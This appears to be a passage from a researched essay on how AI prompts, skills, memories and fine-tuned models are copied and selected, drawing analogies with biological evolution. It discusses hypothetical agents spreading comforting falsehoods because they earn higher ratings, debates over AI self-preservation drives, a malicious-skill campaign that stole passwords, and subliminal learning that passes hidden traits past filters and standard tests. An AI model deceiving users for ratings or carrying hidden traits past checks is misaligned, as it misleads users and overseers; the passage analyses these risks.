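Later instances inherit saved programs unchanged unless someone edits them, and the programs stay separate from one another. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of how AI systems keep learning, describes an earlier agent called Voyager that wrote its skills as code and stored them in a growing library. Because each skill was a separate item, learning a new one did not interfere with the old ones. Genes are also inherited as separate units, whereas a summary of several summaries tends to blend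 its sources.

Prompts and memories are less secure. Karten warns that misleading evidence can corrupt the agent's picture of a game, so the system gives every memory a confidence score, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for a rule the agent has confirmed repeatedly. An edit that helps with the current task can also damage something that worked before. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) checks which abilities survive each accepted update, because repeated improvement does not show whether a scaffold has kept its earlier abilities. *Prime Agent* saves every version of an edit with its trigger and intended effect, so that people can trace a change and undo it. It also prevents edits to the agent's base prompt.

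Each of these self-edits starts a new generation by the definition used so far, because it derives a new template from an old one. But every game in Karten's experiment had only one line of descent, with one current version at a time. The agent improved by learning and passed the results to its later versions. There were no rival versions that left more or fewer copies. Other agents could inherit the results only if someone started a new agent from the saved files or if developers shared the skills.

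### From transcripts back into the weights

Instances can also affect the base model. A developer may keep the full transcripts of the instances' work and use them to train a later model, a use *Prime Agent* mentions for the records its agents produce. *Continual Learning in Transition* describes a more direct method, SKILL0, which first builds up skills in the scaffold and then trains them into the weights, so the model no longer depends on the files.

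In this case the immediate reader is a training program, possibly months after the instance ended. A single transcript is one of a vast number, and little of it may be recognisable in the new model. But whatever does survive reaches every instance of that model, and it can include dispositions as well as facts. If the developer trains only on conversations that customers rated highly, the habits of the highly rated instances will become more common. Those instances then have something like offspring, although none of them has any particular descendant. (A model can also pick up traits by training on the output of a different model.)

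Outsiders can rarely tell whether a given session has had such an effect. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked together on related problems for almost a year and had put all their drafts into Codex. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a blog post about OpenAI's announcement, Willison (2026) quotes Buckmaster's account of asking OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but left the question about training unanswered. OpenAI has stated that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that it is unlikely, but not impossible, that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

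### Drexler's argument

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks that short-lived instances are the wrong place to look for evolution. *The Resource Frame* (2026) starts from the principle that the selection process determines which traits persist. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, and an animal that dies before reproducing passes on nothing, so every ability that animals have developed in the service of survival and reproduction. In machine learning, selection acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, according to how well the resulting system does its tasks. No step rewards a system for continuing to exist. Many AI products also combine several models for a brief job and then dissolve the arrangement, so it's hard to say what would survive.

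Drexler concludes that AI systems will not develop a drive for self-preservation by default, though he accepts that they can learn survival-minded behaviour from human writing and that some designs could produce lasting goals. He expects persistent memory and accumulated skills to be useful, but argues that knowledge can persist without a persistent individual. In what he calls fleet learning, many instances receive the same parameter updates based on their combined experience.

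In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues against a paper on "evolvable AI" by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. A moth with deceptive markings leaves more offspring if the deception works. A deployed language model that deceives someone gains nothing comparable, Boudry argues, because its future copying doesn't depend on the result. One reader replied that agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time, that this span is doubling roughly every seven months, and that agents with stable long-term goals will soon follow. That may be so, but an agent that runs for a year and leaves no notes contributes as little to its successors as one that runs for a minute.

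Drexler and Boudry are right about the instance of the parcel agent that forgets everything, but their argument is weaker for the template. If customers give higher ratings to an agent that tells them comforting falsehoods, and the firm copies the highest-rated template, then deception does lead to more copies.

With memory, the problem extends to what individual instances learn. Drexler's description still fits agents that share a memory, since they all receive the same knowledge, but his list of what selection acts on should also include the memory entries. Entries that agents keep marking as relevant may stay while others are removed, but the ones that stay aren't necessarily good for the firm. A lesson such as "offer a refund as soon as the customer sounds annoyed" could earn excellent ratings while costing the firm a lot of money.

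Private memory is the harder case for him. If a firm regularly starts new agents from the saved notes and skills of its most successful ones, an agent's history affects how many successors it has, and those successors resemble it more than they resemble other agents. Selection then acts on what a single running agent has built up, even though the parameters, architecture and training procedure stay the same. This need not favour self-preservation, since the firm still chooses which agents to copy. But a trait that helps an agent appear successful could spread even if no one trained it into the model or wrote it into the original prompt.

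In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a short reply to Müller and colleagues, Rana and Singh (2026) cite Continual Harness as a reason to check for this possibility before an agent's release. They want assessors to ask whether a system can create new instances, whether its prompts, memories and tools persist and can be inherited, how these vary, what pressures select among them, and what the system can reach in the outside world. They also want developers of high-impact agents to record the lineage of system prompts, memory states and tool libraries. The letter contains no data on how many deployed systems would meet these criteria. Continual Harness, as Karten tested it, had persistent and changing files but made no competing copies of itself. An operator could do the copying by hand, saving the files from the best run and starting the next hundred agents from them.

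## How prompts and scaffolds are copied and changed

Developers copy prompts and agent code every day, and an operator who copies a successful agent's files by hand is doing the same thing. Nearly all of this material is text, so an exact copy takes seconds to make. People and models then edit the copies, test some of them, and publish or abandon the results.

### How a file becomes a new variant

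Besides system prompts, developers copy context files, skills, tool configurations and, as the largest unit, an agent's whole codebase. A context file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, holds standing instructions that a coding agent reads when it works on a project, such as how to run the project's tests. A skill is a package of instructions for one kind of job, such as filling in a spreadsheet. Its main file, SKILL.md, contains a short label with the skill's name and purpose, instructions in ordinary prose and often some code. A tool configuration lists the programs an agent may call and what it may do with them.

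A developer can copy a public codebase by forking it on GitHub, a site that hosts open-source projects. A fork is a complete copy that links back to the original. Pasting a single file or paragraph into another project is just as easy but leaves no link.

Either way, the copy can be exact. Boudry and Friederich compare this with DNA, where copying gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong before the cell's repair machinery corrects most of the errors. They also complain that Hendrycks doesn't specify whether mutations in an AI population would be copying errors or deliberate changes, or whether they would be small or large.

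People change public skills on purpose, and the changes vary widely in size. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives examples whose origins are documented on GitHub. One developer's copy of Anthropic's skill for Word documents matches the original in all 20,056 characters. Another developer added one line, a category label, to a 17,056-character skill for making animated images. A third added about 2,700 characters to a spreadsheet skill, including an instruction to load their own background file, and left the original 10,600-character routine unchanged. In the most drastic edit, a developer took a skill for testing website security, moved all 26 blocks of code out of the file and replaced the instructions with links to 24 smaller skills, though the label still named the original author.

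Some variants have to pass a test on real customers, as Nubank's did, while others face a weaker check. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 216,938 skills, about half of them written by a language model. A model also scores each new skill for clarity, accuracy and how directly an agent could act on it, and only skills that pass go into the library. The score does not measure whether agents do better work with the skill. A program can also run the whole cycle of copying, editing and choosing, as in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*.

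When a firm changes a prompt in a private codebase, the old wording survives only in the version history, if the firm keeps one. A skill in a public registry can stay listed indefinitely after its author abandons it.

### One instruction in three prompts

The hypothetical firm's parcel agent starts with prompt A, written for a shoe shop. An employee edits a copy to make B. When a furniture shop later becomes a customer, the firm has a model shorten B and adapt it for that shop, producing C.

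| Prompt A | Prompt B, edited from A by a person | Prompt C, adapted from B by a model |
|---|---|---|
| You answer questions about orders from a shoe shop. | You answer questions about orders from a shoe shop. | You handle order questions for a furniture shop. |
| Check the tracking page before you reply. | Check the tracking page before you reply. | Check tracking first. |
| If a parcel is over five days late, offer a replacement. | If a parcel is over five days late, apologise once and offer a replacement. | Over five days late: apologise once, offer a replacement. |
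| Pass refund requests to a person. | Pass refund requests to a person. | Refunds go to a person. |

All three prompts contain the instruction about late parcels. B adds the words "apologise once", and C keeps them even though the model reworded every sentence. Someone who found these prompts without any records could infer that C is more closely related to B than to A, because only B and C contain those words. Biologists reconstruct family trees in much the same way, from features that arose once and that only some of the descendants share.

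The five-day limit is even better evidence of copying. It makes sense for shoes, but furniture often takes weeks to arrive, and a six-day delay is little reason to send a second sofa. Two people writing separate prompts for furniture shops might well both write "check tracking first", but they would be unlikely to choose a five-day limit. The limit also shows how a harmless instruction can become expensive when somebody copies it into a new setting without thinking about it.

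### Counting skills and their copies

Public skills multiplied quickly. *SkillsBench* (2026) counted about 2,014,000 of them across GitHub, marketplaces and partner companies. The number of new skills per day first reached 100 on 16 October 2025 and peaked at 33,692 on 7 April 2026. The total may include some skills more than once, because *SkillsBench* removed duplicates only within each source.

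Two estimates of how many skills are copies differ widely. Zhu and colleagues analysed 137,470 skills from SkillsMP, a registry that indexes skill files on GitHub, and found that 14.6% were exact duplicates. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) examined a snapshot of 1,434,046 retrievable skills from the same registry, taken on 6 June 2026, and found that only 0.52% of the records had identical contents. Differences in sample size and date may explain some of the gap, but neither percentage is a safe estimate for skills in general.

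Zhu and colleagues also built a detector for near-copies. It compares the labels, prose and code of two skills separately, then combines the results into one score. The detector matched 66.8% of the skills with at least one other at its strictest setting, and 89% at a looser one. In 95% of the matched pairs, the two skills belonged to different authors. Some accounts collect and republish other people's skills in bulk, but after excluding the ten most prolific accounts, 56.1% of the remaining skills still had a match.

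These shares are probably too high. The detector scored about 5 billion pairs and flagged 1.06 million, or roughly one in 5,000. If it wrongly matched one unrelated pair in 10,000, half a million of the matches would be false. The researchers tested it on a few hundred pairs, too few to rule out an error rate that low. Half the pairs in the main test were real copies, and the researchers acknowledge that the detector may be less precise in a collection where most pairs are unrelated.

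The estimate that the 137,470 skills represent only 56,043 distinct concepts is even shakier. It treats skills as one concept if a chain of matches connects them, so A and C count as the same when both resemble B. One such chain contains 61,651 skills, nearly half of the sample, and accounts for about three-quarters of the supposed redundancy. It is hard to believe that all of these are the same skill.

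The finding that copies usually differ looks more reliable. Among skills that share a name, 97% of pairs have different contents. A few of these pairs may be coincidences, since two developers can both call a skill "code-review", but the documented forks also mix old text with new edits.

Zhu and colleagues also report that 67% of the skills in these families have a more complete relative, meaning one that at least matches them on length, amount of code and coverage in prose, and exceeds them on at least one of these. The researchers warn against reading completeness as quality, and a longer skill can be a worse one, so this figure is not enough to show that better variants appear without displacing worse ones.

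### How often people edit the files, and how long they last

*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites studies of AGENTS.md context files in thousands of projects that found developers update them frequently. Because these projects keep version histories, researchers can work out when each sentence in a file was added or removed. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of context files, records the exact version of every file it analysed, and at least one public dataset contains full histories of such files.

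Skill registries have no such record. Zhu and colleagues note that skills usually lack version histories and fields that name a parent, so a registry entry doesn't show how often its author has edited the text or what it came from. The closest measure to a death rate is the share of listed skills whose files are gone. About 21% of the skills that Zhu and colleagues tried to fetch were unavailable, mostly because somebody had deleted the project or made it private. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, the share was about 13%. Neither figure gives a lifespan, because a missing skill may have been online for a week or for half a year. A project that was made private may also still be in daily use.

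### Published is not the same as used

Most counts of skills and context files cover what people have published. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) deliberately included files from unpopular and neglected projects among its roughly 138,000 distinct skill files. That is right for a census, but a skill nobody has ever run then counts as much as one that runs a million times a day.

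Downloads are a closer measure of use. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) found that 58,311 of 133,149 skills on a marketplace called skills.sh, or 44%, had at least ten downloads a week. Each download puts a copy where somebody could edit it, so download counts give some indication of how likely a skill is to have descendants, though many downloads may be repeat installations of the same file.

For whole codebases, the most common measure is GitHub stars, which work like public bookmarks. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* reports that OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, had 240,000 stars by early 2026. The star count doesn't show how many people run OpenClaw or how many have changed their copy.

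Many projects that coding agents contribute to have no context files. *Agent READMEs* (2025) searched 8,370 such projects and found context files in 1,925. Even when a project has a file for agents, they often don't read it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study by Yang, He and Zhou of projects that have rules for AI contributors. Unless reminded, agents opened the file with the rules in only 12 of 347 runs. This figure excludes AGENTS.md, which the agents loaded automatically. An unread file can still be copied, because a developer who forks a project copies everything in it. There is almost no selection on such a file's instructions to agents.

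### The same text on another model

An agent's behaviour depends on its base model as well as its prompt, so an exact copy of a prompt can produce different behaviour as soon as the model changes. Nubank had to add an instruction for GPT-5 for this reason. This single case doesn't show how often prompts fail to transfer.

Even on a single model, the similarity of two prompts' wording can be a poor guide to how similarly agents behave. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes an experiment in which adding one sentence raised the share of agents' choices that followed the project's code from 4.2% to 91.4%. By contrast, McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions with differently structured instruction files and could not detect any effect of the structure on how well the agent complied. Comparing texts is therefore an unreliable way to measure heredity, because agents may behave very differently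 under prompts that share 99% of their words and identically under prompts that look unalike.

The overall benefit of context files is uncertain. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents with these files made more tool calls and cost more, without a clear gain in success. Other studies cited in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* found better results, shorter runs, or no measurable difference in correctness. According to *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, files written by people brought marginal gains, while automatically generated files brought none. If a file barely affects an agent's performance, selecting agents by performance has little effect on the file, however faithfully developers copy it.

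Rules that a program enforces should transfer between models better than rules in a prompt. A tool called ContextCov turns the instructions in an AGENTS.md file into checks that run outside the model. Compliance with the rules was 88.3% with these checks, against 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt. Each check works the same way for every model, so its effect depends less on the base model's habits, although models may respond differently to a failed check.

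A new base model can erase or reverse the advantage of one prompt over another. Suppose a firm has three prompts that settle 66%, 70% and 74% of parcel queries on its old model, and it copies the third into all of its templates. It then switches to a new model on which each of the three would have settled 80%. The firm now has a better agent, and all of its templates still carry the third prompt, but choosing that prompt contributed nothing to the improvement. If the three would instead have settled 82%, 80% and 78% on the new model, the firm has kept the worst one.

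The parts most at risk are those that make up for a weakness in the model. Suppose the old model often miscounted the days since dispatch, so the firm's engineers had a second model check every date. If the new model counts correctly, the check adds cost and delay to each conversation and catches nothing. Facts that no general model could know, such as the shop's returns policy or the format of its order numbers, remain useful. Over several changes of base model, a long-lived template will therefore probably keep its facts about the business and its connections to other software, but lose its tricks for managing particular models. However, engineers may leave an old trick in place because nobody remembers what it was for.

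A prompt is easy to read, unlike a model's weights, but reading it does not reveal how a model will act on it, which complicates safety testing. A firm that moves a prompt to a new model needs to test it again, even if the wording is unchanged. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, expect tests of increasingly complex AI systems to be "phenotypic", meaning based on what the system does, and warn that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures.

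### Borrowing and redesign as objections

Boudry and Friederich accept that the copying of products can satisfy Lewontin's minimal conditions, but they doubt that natural selection then explains very much. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, in which populations lie closer to or further from the textbook case of evolution along several dimensions. These include how faithfully offspring copy their parents and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck.

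Boudry and Friederich first place AI far from the textbook case of selection because developers borrow from each other. In the textbook case, offspring get their traits from one or two parents, so lines of descent form a tree whose branches stay separate. Companies, however, take ideas from competitors all the time. Biologists call this horizontal transmission when the source belongs to the same generation, and oblique transmission when it belongs to an older one but is not a parent. They argue that as developers share improvements across lineages, the branches merge and selection "loses traction".

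How much borrowing weakens selection among templates depends on how developers choose what to borrow. Suppose one template in ten contains the instruction to apologise once, and templates with it leave 20% more copies than the rest. After a generation of plain copying, the instruction's share rises from 10% to about 11.8%. If half of the new templates instead took that part of their text from a template picked at random in the old population, the share would rise only to 10.9%, which is half the gain. If all of them did, it would not rise at all. But developers seldom pick at random. If they seek out prompts that work well and copy the instruction from them, it spreads faster than it would through the copying of whole templates alone. Selection then acts on the instruction itself, and the number of copies left by the templates that carry it matters less.

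Redesign is a different problem because engineers understand, imperfectly, what a change will do, so they can replace a whole design at once where natural selection would need many small steps. Boudry and Friederich add that the same is true of AI systems that redesign themselves. This matters because selection builds complicated traits by accumulating small improvements, and a prompt written from scratch inherits none of them.

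Such prompts and skills are common. The pipeline behind SkillCenter generated 114,565 skills, more than half of the library, from journal articles, web pages and other documents. These skills have no parent skill. They resemble one another because the same pipeline wrote them all to a fixed format, and they would do so regardless of how good earlier skills were.

In discussing markets, Boudry and Friederich write that companies sometimes design products from scratch, but that products much more often form lineages. They also note that Lewontin's conditions do not specify where variation comes from, so an edit counts as variation even if its author knew exactly what it would do. A developer who adds one useful line to a 17,000-character skill directs the change but still passes on almost everything the skill's earlier authors wrote. How much selection can shape these files therefore depends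 on how often people edit an existing file rather than start again. This cannot be determined from the registries, because they do not record which file each new one was derived from.

### What bacteria show

Bacteria also borrow from their neighbours, taking genetic material directly from them as well as inheriting it from their parents. LMU Munich's *How bacteria domesticate foreign DNA* (2026) describes this process, called horizontal gene transfer. It is one way antibiotic resistance passes between quite different kinds of bacteria. Once a cell has a resistance gene, the drug kills its rivals and the cell's descendants take over by natural selection.

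*Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, an article in The Brighter Side of News, describes a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that compares gene transfer with AI systems that borrow or adapt modules of code instead of waiting for a lucky random change. The paper also points to adapters, small sets of extra weights that plug into a base model, and to the merging of models. Both would let AI systems keep useful changes and recombine them.

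Boudry and Friederich had already mentioned gene transfer among bacteria. The comparison shows that borrowing alone cannot exempt a population from selection. Müller and his co-authors cite borrowing to argue that AI could evolve much faster than living things, whereas Boudry and Friederich cite it to argue that such evolution would be less Darwinian. Both could be right, since learning and search, as in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, can speed up adaptation and reduce the role of selection.

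Bacteria can also change in large leaps, by acquiring a whole cluster of genes, enough to make a new chemical compound, in a single event. According to *Inter-species horizontal transfer of biosynthetic gene clusters*, competition and the demands of new habitats strongly influence which clusters they keep. Installing a finished skill in an agent is similar, since the agent gains a complete ability that earlier users have already tried out. The comparison does not cover a newly invented skill, which has no history like the gene cluster's evolution in its previous hosts.

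Borrowed genes often work badly in the recipient. *Plug-and-play evolution of the Klebsiella pneumoniae capsule locus enables serotype exchange* notes that a gene's effect depends on the rest of the recipient's genome. A new gene can disrupt the cell's regulation, sometimes so badly that further mutations are needed to compensate, and biologists think borrowed genes rarely succeed in the long term. A borrowed passage can similarly conflict with the rest of a prompt, for instance if it tells the agent to offer a replacement and another line forbids any offer without a manager's approval. Text is easier to repair than a genome, though, because a developer can ask a model to adapt the passage to the new prompt and have the result in seconds.

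The more important difference may be how much material is exchanged. A bacterium inherits nearly all of its genes from its parent cell and only occasionally acquires genes from others. If developers assembled each new prompt from passages found in a dozen places, individual passages could still spread by selection, but successful combinations would break up before they could spread. It would then be hard for selection to produce a risky behaviour that needs three particular instructions together, although one that fits into a single sentence would spread as easily as any other popular line.

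### Tracing a variant's ancestors

Plain copying gives each variant one parent, which a fork's link or a project's version history can identify. If a prompt borrows passages from different sources, an investigator has to trace each passage separately. This was necessary for a malware campaign called ClawHavoc, in which attackers slipped more than 1,200 malicious skills into the OpenClaw ecosystem in January 2026. Zhu and colleagues identified 22 skills in their sample that ran the campaign's password-stealing program. The detector matched these with very similar skills (scores of 0.94 to 0.96), but both skills contained the malicious code in only three of the matches. In the rest, the matching skill had the same legitimate instructions without the malicious code. Comparing whole files would therefore have led mostly to harmless skills, and only a search for the malicious code itself could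 find the other malicious copies.

A match between two skills also does not show which came first, whether both came from a third skill that has since disappeared, or whether two developers with the same problem independently wrote similar things. Rana and Singh want developers to keep lineage records, which would show this for direct descendants, and to sign each variant, which would show who released it and whether anyone had altered it since. Neither measure would identify the source of a pasted paragraph unless the person who pasted it recorded where it came from.

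Redesign can remove all textual evidence of copying. A model that reads five public prompts and writes a sixth in its own words may carry over their approach without repeating a sentence. An investigator could compare how the resulting agents behave, but if they share a base model, that could also explain any similarity.

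## What fine-tuned models inherit from their parents

A fine-tune starts from its parent's weights, so it inherits most of what it shares with other models on the same base. Selection among fine-tunes also depends on whether anybody builds new models from them, and on whether those new models inherit the traits that distinguish their parent from its relatives.

### Ways to make one model from another

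Suppose the firm with the parcel agent moves to an open model and trains it on old support conversations. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The new model is the same size as its parent and starts as an exact copy, so it keeps whatever training doesn't change.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is cheaper. It freezes the parent's weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula for changing one such table, W₀:

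W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin tables of numbers learned during training. The rank r sets how thin they are, and α scales the adapter's effect. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 8 adds about 65,000 numbers to the original 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the parent model exactly.

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it can run on cheaper hardware. It needs no further training, and the copy usually behaves much like the original. Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them, so the resulting model has more than one parent.

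In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher's output. This may be only the teacher's text, or it may also include the probability the teacher gave to each possible next word. The student's weights come from its own base model, not from the teacher, and only some of its behaviour comes from the teacher.

An adapter works only with the base model it was trained for, so the firm has to train a new one when it changes base models. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed complained about this repeated work. If the firm reuses the same support conversations, habits that came from them can return, but quirks that arose by chance in the first training run will probably disappear.

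### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest public site for sharing models, and people who upload a fine-tune there can add a tag naming its parent. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg collected the records of 1.86 million models and used these tags to draw family trees.

One family tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. The base model has 18 children, of which five are fine-tunes and the rest are quantised copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. Other families are much larger, and some lines run to nearly 40 generations, but many trees are wide and shallow, with one popular model that has many direct children.

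Long lines of descent are unusual. There are 191,072 recorded links from a parent to a fine-tune. About 21% of these fine-tunes have a recorded grandparent, and about 6% have a recorded great-grandparent.

To measure family likeness, the researchers compared the models' metadata, the short structured text that lists a model's licence, task, languages, software library and other labels. They counted the terms in each text, gave rare terms more weight, and calculated a similarity score from 0 (no terms in common) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions). They found the same overall pattern when they repeated the analysis with simpler counts, with character-by-character comparison, and with model cards, the longer descriptions that accompany many models.

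Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs, but siblings (two fine-tunes of the same parent) resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite result, because two siblings would differ by two sets of errors, while a parent and child would differ by only one. The siblings must therefore have changed in similar directions. For example, if a parent lists ten languages and a restrictive licence, and two developers each label their fine-tune as English-only with a permissive licence, the two fine-tunes match each other but not the parent.

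The labels change in a common direction, but they also pass Lewontin's test for heredity, which compares a child's likeness to its own parent with its likeness to other members of the parent's generation. Laufer and colleagues made this comparison in trees where a model had both a parent and an "uncle" (the parent's sibling), and found that the model was on average more similar to its parent.

Licences changed in about 15% of recorded links, mostly from the special licences of companies such as Google and Meta towards permissive ones such as Apache 2.0. A single ordering of the 20 most common licences accounted for 84% of the changes. Some of these changes may breach the parent's terms. Fine-tunes also listed fewer languages than their parents, with a strong drift towards English. The stated task changed in 23% of links. Derived models' cards were about half as long as their parents', and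 about 30% of derived models had cards with wording that marked them as automatically generated.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressures may explain these drifts. That may be right, but the drifts are changes between parent and child, so they belong to the transmission term in Price's equation. Showing selection would require evidence that, for example, models with permissive licences have more descendants than models with restrictive ones.

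More fundamentally, the study compares descriptions of models, not their weights or behaviour. A developer can change a licence without changing the weights, and a fine-tune can become ruder or less honest while its metadata stays the same. Some of the similarity may also come from software, since two people who use the same training tool can get the same labels and stock model card. Siblings also carry a tag naming their shared parent, which the parent itself lacks. Unless the researchers removed this tag, it makes siblings look more alike.

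### Comparing what models write

In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared models by their answers. They gave every model the same 600 questions or text fragments, 100 from each of six public test sets. A second program turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that "holiday" and "vacation" get similar lists. They joined each model's 600 lists end to end and compressed the results to 128 numbers per model with a random projection, a method that roughly preserves the distances between them. They call these 128 numbers the model's DNA. Models that give similar answers have similar DNA, whatever their internal design.

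The paper's proof that DNA is inherited is less informative than it sounds because it follows from the paper's definitions. The paper defines evolution as any change that shifts a model's behaviour by less than a set amount, and defines DNA so that small shifts in behaviour cause small shifts in DNA. Experiments are needed to show whether real fine-tuning causes only a small shift in behaviour.

The main experiment covered 305 models from 153 organisations. The researchers took 83 pairs of related models from Hugging Face's records and drew another 83 pairs at random to stand for unrelated ones. A classifier trained on four-fifths of the pairs judged 92% to 93% of the rest correctly, depending on the program that encoded the models' answers. Guessing that two models are related whenever they come from the same organisation was right 59% of the time. On a map of all 305 models, fine-tunes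 generally lay near their bases. Qwen models trained on output from DeepSeek, a different model, still lay near other Qwen models, which suggests that the inherited weights influenced their position more than DeepSeek's output did.

But random pairs usually come from different families, so the classifier mostly had to distinguish between families such as Llama and Qwen. When Wu and colleagues used only models that split text into tokens the same way as Qwen, accuracy fell to between 83% and 87%. About two-thirds of those pairs were related, so a classifier that labelled every pair "related" would have scored almost 70%. Heredity among fine-tunes requires a fine-tune to be closer to its parent than to its parent's siblings, and neither test measured this.

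Some of the classifier's apparent mistakes were sensible, such as linking Qwen2.5 models to Qwen3 models. The researchers attribute many such cases to gaps in Hugging Face's records. But they also list a link between Falcon 7B and a Qwen programming model, which come from different organisations. Similar answers alone cannot show whether that link is an error or the two models learned from similar data.

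In another experiment, the researchers fully fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on mathematics problems. Training on just ten problems moved its DNA by 0.69, and training on 10,000 moved it by 0.80. It is odd that ten problems had most of the effect of 10,000. Part of the 0.69 shift may be noise, because the models' word choice is partly random and even an unchanged model would answer differently on a second run.

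### Traits hidden in training data

A student can also pick up a teacher's traits from output that seems unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. To repeat the experiment, Nief and colleagues gave a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loves a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without showing it the teacher's system prompt. Finally, they asked the student 50 different questions about its favourite animal and collected 100 answers to each.

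Qwen2.5 7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% after training, with a rank-32 adapter, on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The numbers contained no reference to wolves that a human reader or keyword filter could detect.

The effect is fragile. With the same teacher and system prompts, the figure was 1% at rank 2 and 22% at rank 256. Some animals, such as dolphins, did not transfer at all. For the trait to appear, the test also had to use the same system prompt as training. One student trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt but only 0.9% under Qwen's usual one. A developer who tested it only under the usual prompt would have missed the trait.

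*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises two findings about how a teacher model's preference passes to a student. The first is that a prompt such as "you love owls" works much like adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity, and that the student's training teaches it a similar addition. The second is that the signal is mainly at a few positions in the teacher's text, where teachers with different preferences would have produced different tokens. Hiding those positions from the student removes most of the effect.

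Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student had the same base model. Their theoretical explanation is that if both start from the same weights, then under certain conditions, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. The student can then pick up traits that the output never mentions.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much of the base model has to match between teacher and student. The experiments used small open models whose starting weights and training data are known, mainly Pythia with 160 million parameters. Each student learned from number lists written by a teacher with a favourite animal, while control students learned from lists by a teacher without one. The table gives the share of students who preferred the animal more strongly than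 every control student did, and the typical size of the increase among those students.

| What teacher and student have in common | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither starting weights nor order of training data | 19% | 0.8 |
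| Model family, but not size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Neither family nor architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A common base is therefore not strictly necessary, but transfer through number lists is far stronger with one. Transfer between different Pythia models was detectable after fairly short training, but it was often strongest after much longer training, which also made the student somewhat worse at ordinary language.

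The advantage of a common base largely disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. This is easier to explain than transfer through text, because a teacher with this preference gives bear-related words a higher probability even where it doesn't write them. When the experiment used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the comparison greatly reduced the transfer.

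The two studies reached different results with full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared without an adapter and called it an artefact of LoRA, while Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia with full fine-tuning. The models differed greatly in size and training, so both results may be correct, and neither shows how often the effect occurs in commercial training.

The copying is also imprecise. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training changed the student's preference for each of 30 related traits. For example, a student whose teacher preferred emerald could gain a stronger preference for green than for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's trait gained the most in about a quarter of cases, compared with the one in 30 expected by chance. Students tend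 to inherit something close to the teacher's trait, so the trait could drift over several generations.

These experiments mostly tested harmless preferences, and a dangerous disposition might transfer more or less easily. But they show that something written in one agent's system prompt can end up in another model's weights. If the parcel firm trains a new model on conversations written by its old agent, it may pass on more than the visible content. The risk is probably highest when the old agent and the new model share a base model, as a small firm's often will. Horizontal copying can also happen this way, since the teacher can be a competitor's fine-tuned model.

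### Learning from a parent's output, again and again

A student can later teach other models, which can then teach others. Gilestro treats this succession as repeated random sampling and represents a parent's knowledge as a list of items, each with a frequency. The parent produces a set number of examples, and the child learns each item at its frequency in those examples. If an item is missing from the examples, the child doesn't learn it and can't pass it on to its descendants.

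Suppose one in 200 support conversations is about customs paperwork, and the firm trains each new model on 200 conversations written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of the 200 mentions customs, in which case the new model learns nothing about it, however useful that knowledge would be.

Gilestro saw the same kind of loss in a network that draws handwritten digits. The first network drew 30 kinds of digit, counting different stroke thicknesses separately. Each later network trained only on its predecessor's drawings, and after 15 generations only one kind was left. When about 10% of the training images in every generation were real digits, all 30 kinds survived. Trained networks don't follow the sampling model exactly. The digit network favoured its most common drawings and lost variety faster than the model predicts, while networks that generated sequences lost it more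 slowly.

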